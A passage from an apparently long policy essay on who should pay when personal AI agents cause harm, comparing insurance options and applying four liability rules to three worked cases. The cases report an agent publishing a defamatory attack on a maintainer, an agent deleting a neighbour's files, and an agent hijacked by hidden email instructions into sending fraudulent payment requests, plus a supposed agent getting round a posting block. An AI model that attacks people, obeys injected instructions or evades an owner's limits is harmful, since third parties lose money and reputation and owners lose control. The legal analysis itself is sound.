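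The new AI exclusions that insurers are adopting are for businesses. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, issued them in January 2026. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", describes one that removes cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which normally includes defamation) connected with generative AI. The form defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content such as text or code, which would include the models behind today's agents.

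These exclusions are optional additions to commercial general liability policies. They do not change a hobbyist's household policy, although a household insurer could write its own exclusion. A freelancer could be left uncovered if their household policy excludes business and their commercial policy excludes AI.

That gap may be growing. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms. The law firm Fenwick observes that insurers' policies used to not mention AI, but now sometimes expressly cover it and more often exclude it.

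Some companies insure against harm by AI agents. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC, a start-up, combines a safety standard with audits and insurance for companies that sell agents and for their customers. AIUC's examples involve businesses, such as a sales agent that leaks customers' personal details. No insurer appears to advertise a comparable policy for private owners, though one may exist. Owners who are unsure whether they are covered can ask their insurer in writing, naming the harms that worry them.

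### How an insurer can price the risk and demand precautions

An insurer can make a judgment-proof owner more careful by charging less for a safer agent. In the example above, full cover costs $1,000 a year without the precaution and $500 with it, leaving aside the insurer's own expenses. If the law requires full cover, the owner will spend $50 on the precaution to save $500 on the premium. The owner will also stop using the agent if it isn't worth the combined $550.

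Compulsory insurance encourages owners to take a precaution only if the insurer can tell whether they have taken it. Otherwise, careful owners pay the same premium as careless ones. Shavell notes that compulsory insurance can then make people less careful than they were without it, because they no longer risk losing even their own assets. He expects insurers to find it easier to check whether someone has installed a safety device than how they behave.

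Insurers can check how AI agents are set up fairly well, because software can report whether payments need approval, which accounts the agent can reach and how much it can spend. Dog insurers have to rely on cruder methods. Germond's *Understanding Dog Bite Liability and Coverage Issues* advises insurance agents to look at customers' social media posts to identify a dog's breed, and to ask at each renewal whether the family has acquired a pet. But an AI agent's settings don't show whether its owner reads a request before approving it, so an insurer should give larger discounts for limits that the software enforces than for promises to supervise.

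Setting the premium is harder. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* explains that insurers learn what to cover from years of claims, and AI hasn't been in wide use long enough to produce them. Actuarial Review adds that OpenClaw agents behave unpredictably and leave little record of what they did. In one incident, an agent escalated a dispute with an insurance company, which then reopened an investigation, and it wasn't easy to work out why the agent had escalated it.

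Without good data, insurers may refuse to cover whole categories of agents, as some did with dog breeds. An insurer might decline everyone who runs OpenClaw, including a careful owner whose agent can only read the news. Testing each household's agent would probably cost more than the premium, so insurers would do better to rely on independent tests of common products, then ask each owner a few questions about the agent's permissions.

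### When thousands of agents fail together

Insurance pools premiums from many policyholders, most of whom have no accident in a given year, to pay for the few who do. Suppose 100,000 owners each have a one-in-a-thousand chance a year of causing a $50,000 loss, and one accident doesn't make another more likely. The insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $5 million in total, or $50 per owner. In about 19 years out of 20, it will receive between 80 and 120 claims, so it needs only a modest reserve.

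Now suppose that all the owners use the same agent and the only danger is a faulty update. In 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, but in the other year an update causes 10,000 of the agents to do $50,000 of harm each. The average is still 100 claims a year, and $50 per owner still covers the expected cost. But the bad year costs $500 million, which is 100 years of premiums. An insurer that had saved only a few years' premiums would go bankrupt, and the victims would again have nobody to pay them.

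Selling more policies makes total claims more predictable only if the claims are independent. With a million independent owners, the number of claims would usually stay within about 6% of the average, compared with 20% for 100,000. If the million owners all had copies of the same faulty agent, the bad year would cost $5 billion. Dog insurers don't face this problem because dog bites don't have a common cause that could produce thousands of claims at once.

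These figures are invented, and real agents would carry both kinds of risk. One owner's aggressive instructions are unlikely to affect anyone else's agent, but a bug in a popular model could affect nearly everyone who uses it.

An insurer can limit the danger by covering agents built on different companies' models, or by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. It can also cap what it will pay for any one event, but victims of a widespread failure would then share a fixed sum. A government could cover losses above a set level, as the United States has done for terrorism since 2002, but it should charge for the protection. Otherwise taxpayers would subsidise the developers whose products are most likely to fail on a large scale.

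### Comparing the ways to pay

#### Compulsory insurance for owners

Compulsory insurance would cost each owner in the independent example about $50 a year, plus the insurer's expenses. It would give the victim someone to claim from and make owners pay for the risks they create. A legislature could limit the requirement to owners who give an agent high-risk powers, such as publishing without approval.

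Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that insurance requirements can shut people with few assets out of worthwhile activities. This is more likely because insurers lack data, so they may charge far more than the real risk justifies or refuse to sell at all. Requiring owners to have enough savings to pay for any accident would be worse, because it would exclude someone who was willing to pay the $1,000 of expected harm but didn't have $1 million in the bank.

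Enforcement is the other difficulty, since the secretive owners whom victims most need to be insured would be the likeliest to ignore the requirement.

#### Cover bundled into the subscription

A developer could buy insurance for all its customers and include the cost in the subscription, at a little over $4 a month in the same example. Owners would be covered without thinking about it, much as dog owners are through their household policies. If the insurer charged less for a safer product, the developer would also save money by fixing faults.

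Bundled insurance would need to cover the owner's mistakes as well as product defects. Otherwise, a developer might blame the owner's instructions and leave the victim waiting while the two argued. Careful customers would subsidise reckless ones unless agents with more permissions cost more to insure. A single insurer would also bear the risk of every copy failing at once, so this option needs reinsurance more than the others do. Bundled insurance would not cover people who run free software and a downloaded model at home.

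#### A compensation fund

A fund can pay victims when the owner is uninsured or can't be found. Such funds already exist for car accidents. Shavell cites New Jersey's fund, to which car insurers contributed, and describes it as a way to fill gaps in compulsory insurance.

If one in ten of the 100 claims involved an untraceable or uninsured owner, the fund would need $500,000 a year. Each of the other 90,000 owners would pay about $5.60 a year, which companies that sell subscriptions or access to models could collect. Shambaugh could have applied to the fund without first learning who ran MJ Rathbun, if it covered harm to reputation.

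A fund that paid every claim from a flat levy would be a poor substitute for liability, because such a levy gives nobody a reason to be careful. Any fund should be able to recover what it pays from an owner who is identified later. Fraud would be a greater risk than with dog bites, because a claimant could use an anonymous agent to harm their own business.

#### A cap on private owners' liability

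A cap on liability would protect owners from ruin, but it would leave some victims without full compensation unless somebody else paid the rest. With a cap of $10,000, the victim of a $50,000 accident would be $40,000 short. The cap would make no difference to an owner who has only $5,000. It would mainly help owners who could have paid more than the cap, and it would weaken their reason to take care, just as a lack of assets does.

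A cap on the owner's liability is easier to justify if it equals the compulsory insurance. An owner with the required $100,000 of cover would owe nothing beyond that, and the developer or the fund would pay the rest. Owners who were reckless or let their insurance lapse should lose this protection.

| Option | Who pays | Cost per owner in the example | Who could still go unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
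| Compulsory insurance | Owners | About $50 a year, plus expenses | Victims of owners who ignore the rule |
| Cover in the subscription | Developers, through their prices | About $50 a year, plus expenses | Victims of self-run agents |
| Fund for uninsured and untraceable owners | Whoever pays the levy | About $5.60 a year | Victims of harm the fund doesn't cover |
| Cap of $10,000 | Owners up to the cap, victims above it | No premium | Anyone who loses more than $10,000 |

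Shavell also considers criminal penalties, which can deter people who have no money to lose. They might suit someone who knowingly releases a dangerous agent, but prison is far too harsh for an ordinary lapse in supervision. Victims could instead insure themselves, as drivers do against uninsured motorists. This is reasonable for a business that deals with agents every day, but a volunteer like Shambaugh should not have to buy insurance against other people's software.

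Bundled cover looks like the best place to start for hosted agents, because developers already collect payments and know more than household insurers about what goes wrong. Self-run agents need a fund from the start, since compulsory insurance won't reach owners who stay hidden. A legislature could require insurance for the riskier self-run agents once insurers have seen enough claims to price it. Requiring it before anyone sells the policies would in practice ban those agents.

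## Three accidents decided under four different rules

The choice of liability rule matters much more in some accidents than in others. The three cases below apply four rules to the same facts:

- Under negligence, the owner pays only if they were careless.
- Under the known-propensity rule, the owner is strictly liable once they know, or should know, that the agent has a dangerous tendency.
- Under strict owner liability, the owner pays even if they were careful and had no warning.
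- Under strict developer liability, the developer pays even if it was careful, and the owner pays only for their own fault.

Under the first three rules, a victim who wants money from the developer must prove that the developer was careless. The known-propensity rule appears here on its own, as New York applied it to animals until 2025. If victims could also sue for negligence, as they now can in New York, they would get whichever result was better for them.

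In these examples, all four rules cover financial and reputational loss, unlike many existing laws. For example, section 23 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, reproduced in teaching materials from Lewis & Clark Law School, makes the owner of an abnormally dangerous animal strictly liable only for physical harm, which none of the victims below suffered.

The losses and percentages are invented. Victims bear the share of the loss that was their own fault, and the liable parties divide the rest. Each owner has $10,000 and no insurance, while the developers can pay.

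### Case one: the attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 the agent MJ Rathbun published a post attacking Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer, after he rejected its code. We assume the post cost him $30,000, leaving aside the fabricated quotations in Ars Technica.

The owner is the anonymous person who gave the agent its task and its accounts. The obvious precaution was to read each post before it appeared, which takes no technical skill. If reading a post takes $2 worth of the owner's time and the agent publishes 200 a year, the precaution costs $400 a year. It is worth taking if it lowers the annual chance of a $30,000 loss by more than 1.3 percentage points.

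A court could reasonably find the owner negligent. The agent's personality file had instructions to "have strong opinions" and "call things out", and the owner wanted the agent to blog about its dealings with other people. The owner could argue that nobody had seen an attack like this before, but a hostile post about one of those people was foreseeable, even if the details were not. The agent was also instructed to report any changes it made to the file, so the owner may have had a chance to notice if the agent was becoming more combative.

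Shambaugh would struggle to prove that a developer was careless. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over false statements by ChatGPT and lost, partly because he had no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The owner would therefore owe the full $30,000 under a negligence rule. The owner would owe the same amount under strict owner liability, but Shambaugh would not have to prove that the owner was careless.

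The owner would owe less under the known-propensity rule, because they apparently had no warning before the attack. The agent's report of the criticism gave them that warning, but the post stayed up. If $10,000 of the loss came after the report, the owner would owe only that amount.

Under strict developer liability, the developer would also owe some compensation. Shambaugh found that OpenClaw's default personality file included an instruction to "have opinions" and an invitation for agents to rewrite the file. The developer might still be liable even if the agent had made its own edits. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the EU's new product liability rules cover defects that arise from what a system learns after release, but they do not cover harm to reputation.

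*Acting with AI* also supports dividing the loss. A user who knowingly switches on an autonomous mode may bear more of the blame, but under the paper's approach the design would still be defective if permission to send replies let the agent publish invented allegations without further checks. A split of 80% to the owner and 20% to the developer seems reasonable, so the owner would pay $24,000 and the developer $6,000.

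#### How defamation law changes the result

*The bot that bit back* (2026), from the German internet research institute HIIG, distinguishes responsibility for a harmful statement from responsibility for running a system that can produce one. All four rules concern the second kind, whereas defamation law starts with the statement and who published it.

According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, most American states would require Shambaugh to prove at least negligence, even if the dispute were purely private. On matters of public concern, the Constitution also limits what a legislature can do. Jotwell explains that under the Supreme Court's decision in *Gertz v. Robert Welch*, a private person who proves actual injury can win by showing negligence. The decision also rules out liability without fault. Whether AI agents may contribute to software that millions of people use is probably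 a matter of public concern. If so, none of the strict rules could apply to this post in the United States, and Shambaugh would have to prove negligence regardless of the statute. He could sue only over false statements of fact, not over the agent's opinion of him.

Canadian law would suit him better. According to *When AI Speaks for Itself* (Reingold, Danaher and Burns, 2026), a victim there does not have to prove carelessness, and an owner might count as a publisher for having given the agent its role and objectives, which is close to strict owner liability.

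*New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports that in England the company behind the model might be a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. Here the company could have cut off the agent but probably could not have taken down the post, so the owner remains the more likely defendant.

### Case two: the neighbour's records

Colin, who has no technical training, shares some online folders with his neighbour Denise. She runs a catering business and keeps her invoices in one of them. Colin tells his agent to clear out his shared folders. The agent replies that it will permanently delete 214 files, including some that belong to other people, and asks him to confirm. He clicks "approve" without reading the message. Denise has no other copy, and reconstructing the records costs her $12,000.

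Colin set the task and connected the folders, so he is the owner. He was negligent because he could have foreseen the harm and did not take the easy precaution of reading one message. That message was the only request that day, was in plain language, and mentioned other people's files. Krook observes that an owner can often foresee the steps a task requires, even when an agent's other decisions are unpredictable. Anyone who asks an agent to clear a shared folder can foresee that it will delete shared files.

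*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economics paper on AI agents, would hold account holders responsible for "knowingly overriding required warnings and confirmations". Colin's lawyer would argue that Colin never knew what the warning said. A court should reject that argument, because accepting it would leave people who don't read warnings better off than people who do.

The developer was careless too. Keeping deleted files in a recycle bin for 30 days would have cost very little and prevented the loss. Denise is also partly responsible because she kept her only copy where somebody else could delete it. If the court assigns 50% of the responsibility to Colin, 30% to the developer and 20% to Denise, Colin owes $6,000, the developer owes $3,600 and Denise bears the remaining $2,400.

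Those shares are the same under negligence, strict owner liability and strict developer liability, because both Colin and the developer were at fault. The rules differ mainly in what Denise must prove and whom she can collect from first. Under strict owner liability, she could claim $9,600 from Colin without proving he was careless, and he would then have to recover $3,600 from the developer. Paying her would take nearly all his money until the developer paid him back.

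The known-propensity rule gives a different answer, because Colin had never heard of this agent deleting anyone else's files. He may have known that AI agents sometimes delete things, but American courts generally require more specific knowledge. In *Jay H. Rhodes v. Rodney MacHugh* (Siddoway, 2015), a Washington appeal court refused to hold a ram's owner strictly liable merely because rams are generally dangerous. The owner had to know that this particular ram was dangerous. On that approach, Colin owes nothing and the developer owes $9,600, because the developer is the only careless party who can be held liable under the rule.

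Even a specific warning might not make the owner liable if a court applied section 23 literally. The section covers only tendencies that are "abnormal for the animal's category", and a fault in every copy of an agent is arguably normal for that agent. A legislature adapting the rule should drop the requirement that the tendency be abnormal.

Denise could not rely on the EU's product liability directive, because it excludes data used professionally.

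### Case three: the hijacked agent

Ruth, a retired nurse, lets an agent answer her email. A hijacker sends it a message with hidden instructions, and the agent emails her contacts payment requests in her name. Eight contacts lose $10,000 each, or $80,000 in total, after any refunds from their banks. Nobody can find the hijacker.

A week earlier, the program had offered Ruth a security update that would have blocked the attack. The notice explained that hidden instructions in an email could take over the agent, but she clicked "later". The developer had found the flaw itself, fixed it within days and clearly warned its customers.

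Ruth owned the agent throughout, because she had given it access to her email and could still switch it off. Installing the update would have taken a few minutes and no expertise, so a court could find her negligent for putting it off. She might argue that the hijacker's crime, not her delay, caused the losses. *Operational Agency* (2026), which is mainly about copyright infringement, accepts that a malicious prompt can become a "superseding cause", a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. But the update was meant to stop this kind of attack, so the attack should not excuse Ruth's delay.

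Under negligence, the developer probably owes nothing. It had acted quickly, and A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects developers to be liable only rarely for creating a "source of danger" that somebody else misuses. The taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to owe a duty of care if it has issued updates to deal with risks, which could seem to punish developers for fixing their software. A&O Shearman doubts that developers will stop issuing updates as a result, since failing to fix a known risk could make both accidents and findings of carelessness more likely.

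One of the eight contacts had paid despite a warning from the bank that the account looked fraudulent. A court might halve that person's award, leaving them with a $5,000 loss. The other seven did nothing wrong, so that person's carelessness should not reduce their awards. Under English law, the eighth contact would still recover something, because contributory negligence (the victim's own carelessness) "can reduce but not extinguish liability", according to the taskforce's statement, quoted by Pinsent Masons.

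That leaves $75,000. Ruth owes all of it under negligence and under strict owner liability. She also owes it under the known-propensity rule, because the notice described the specific danger and what to do about it. With only $10,000, she could pay each of the seven careful contacts about $1,333 and the eighth about $667.

Strict developer liability is the only rule that gets these victims much money. If the court assigns one third of the $75,000 to Ruth and two thirds to the developer, she owes $25,000 and the developer owes $50,000. Ruth can pay only $10,000, so the contacts collect $60,000. If the developer is jointly liable, it must also pay the remaining $15,000.

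### The results

The figures in the table are illustrative. They show what each party finally owes or bears if everyone can pay in full, except in the column on what an owner with $10,000 pays. The figures for case one ignore the special rules on defamation.

| Case | Rule | Owner | Developer | Victim | Owner with $10,000 pays | Change that would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
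| One: $30,000 | Negligence | $30,000 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | The owner had blocked unapproved posts, and the agent unforeseeably got round the block |
| One | Known propensity | $10,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $10,000 | The owner knew that the agent had attacked somebody before |
| One | Strict owner liability | $30,000 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | The damaging claims were true |
| One | Strict developer liability | $24,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $10,000 | The owner ordered the attack, which might free the developer |
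| Two: $12,000 | Negligence | $6,000 | $3,600 | $2,400 | $6,000 | The request did not mention other people's files |
| Two | Known propensity | $0 | $9,600 | $2,400 | $0 | A warning had told Colin that this version deleted other people's files |
| Two | Strict owner liability | $6,000 | $3,600 | $2,400 | $6,000 | Denise had agreed that Colin could delete the files |
| Two | Strict developer liability | $6,000 | $3,600 | $2,400 | $6,000 | The request did not mention other people's files |
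| Three: $80,000 | Negligence | $75,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $10,000 | The hijacker used a flaw that the update did not fix |
| Three | Known propensity | $75,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $10,000 | The notice said only "bug fixes" |
| Three | Strict owner liability | $75,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $10,000 | The hijacker sent the requests without using Ruth's agent |
| Three | Strict developer liability | $25,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | Ruth had removed the developer's safeguards |

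The last change matters because, as *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) notes, product liability generally does not cover misuse or later modifications that the maker could not reasonably foresee. If Ruth had disabled the program's protections in a way the maker could not reasonably have foreseen, she could owe the whole $75,000.

In case two, if the approval request had been vaguer, liability for Colin's $6,000 would shift to the developer under both negligence and strict developer liability. A judge should therefore look at exactly what the owner saw on screen before deciding how careless it was to click "approve".

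### Results that supporters would find hard to defend

Negligence does not reliably make those at fault pay, though people often defend it on that ground. Ruth owes $75,000 because she put off one update for a week, while the company that wrote the flawed software owes nothing. If the hijacker had used a different flaw, the same delay would have cost her nothing and her contacts would have borne the entire $80,000.

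The known-propensity rule is meant to give owners fair warning before they become strictly liable. On its own, it lets Colin pay nothing after approving a deletion he hadn't read. It also favours MJ Rathbun's owner for having told the agent "you respond, dont ask me", because an owner who hears less from an agent knows less about it. Asking what the owner should have known reduces this problem, but keeping negligence alongside the rule addresses it more directly.

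Strict owner liability looks worst in a version of Ruth's case where she had installed every update and the hijacker used a flaw that nobody knew about. She would still owe $75,000. Even then, the prospect of liability could persuade her not to let an agent email everyone she knows, so Arbel and colleagues go too far when they argue that making the human pay "supplies no deterrence" where preventing the harm would have been impracticable. But Ruth has only $10,000 to lose, so the rule gives her much less reason to worry about a $75,000 loss than it is meant to.

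Under strict developer liability, the developer in Ruth's case pays twice as much as the customer who ignored its warning, although it found the flaw, fixed it and explained the danger. Supporters could reply that the developer can spread the cost across its customers, and that the contacts would otherwise get almost nothing. The rule also gives the developer a reason to install security updates automatically, which would have prevented the whole loss without relying on Ruth.
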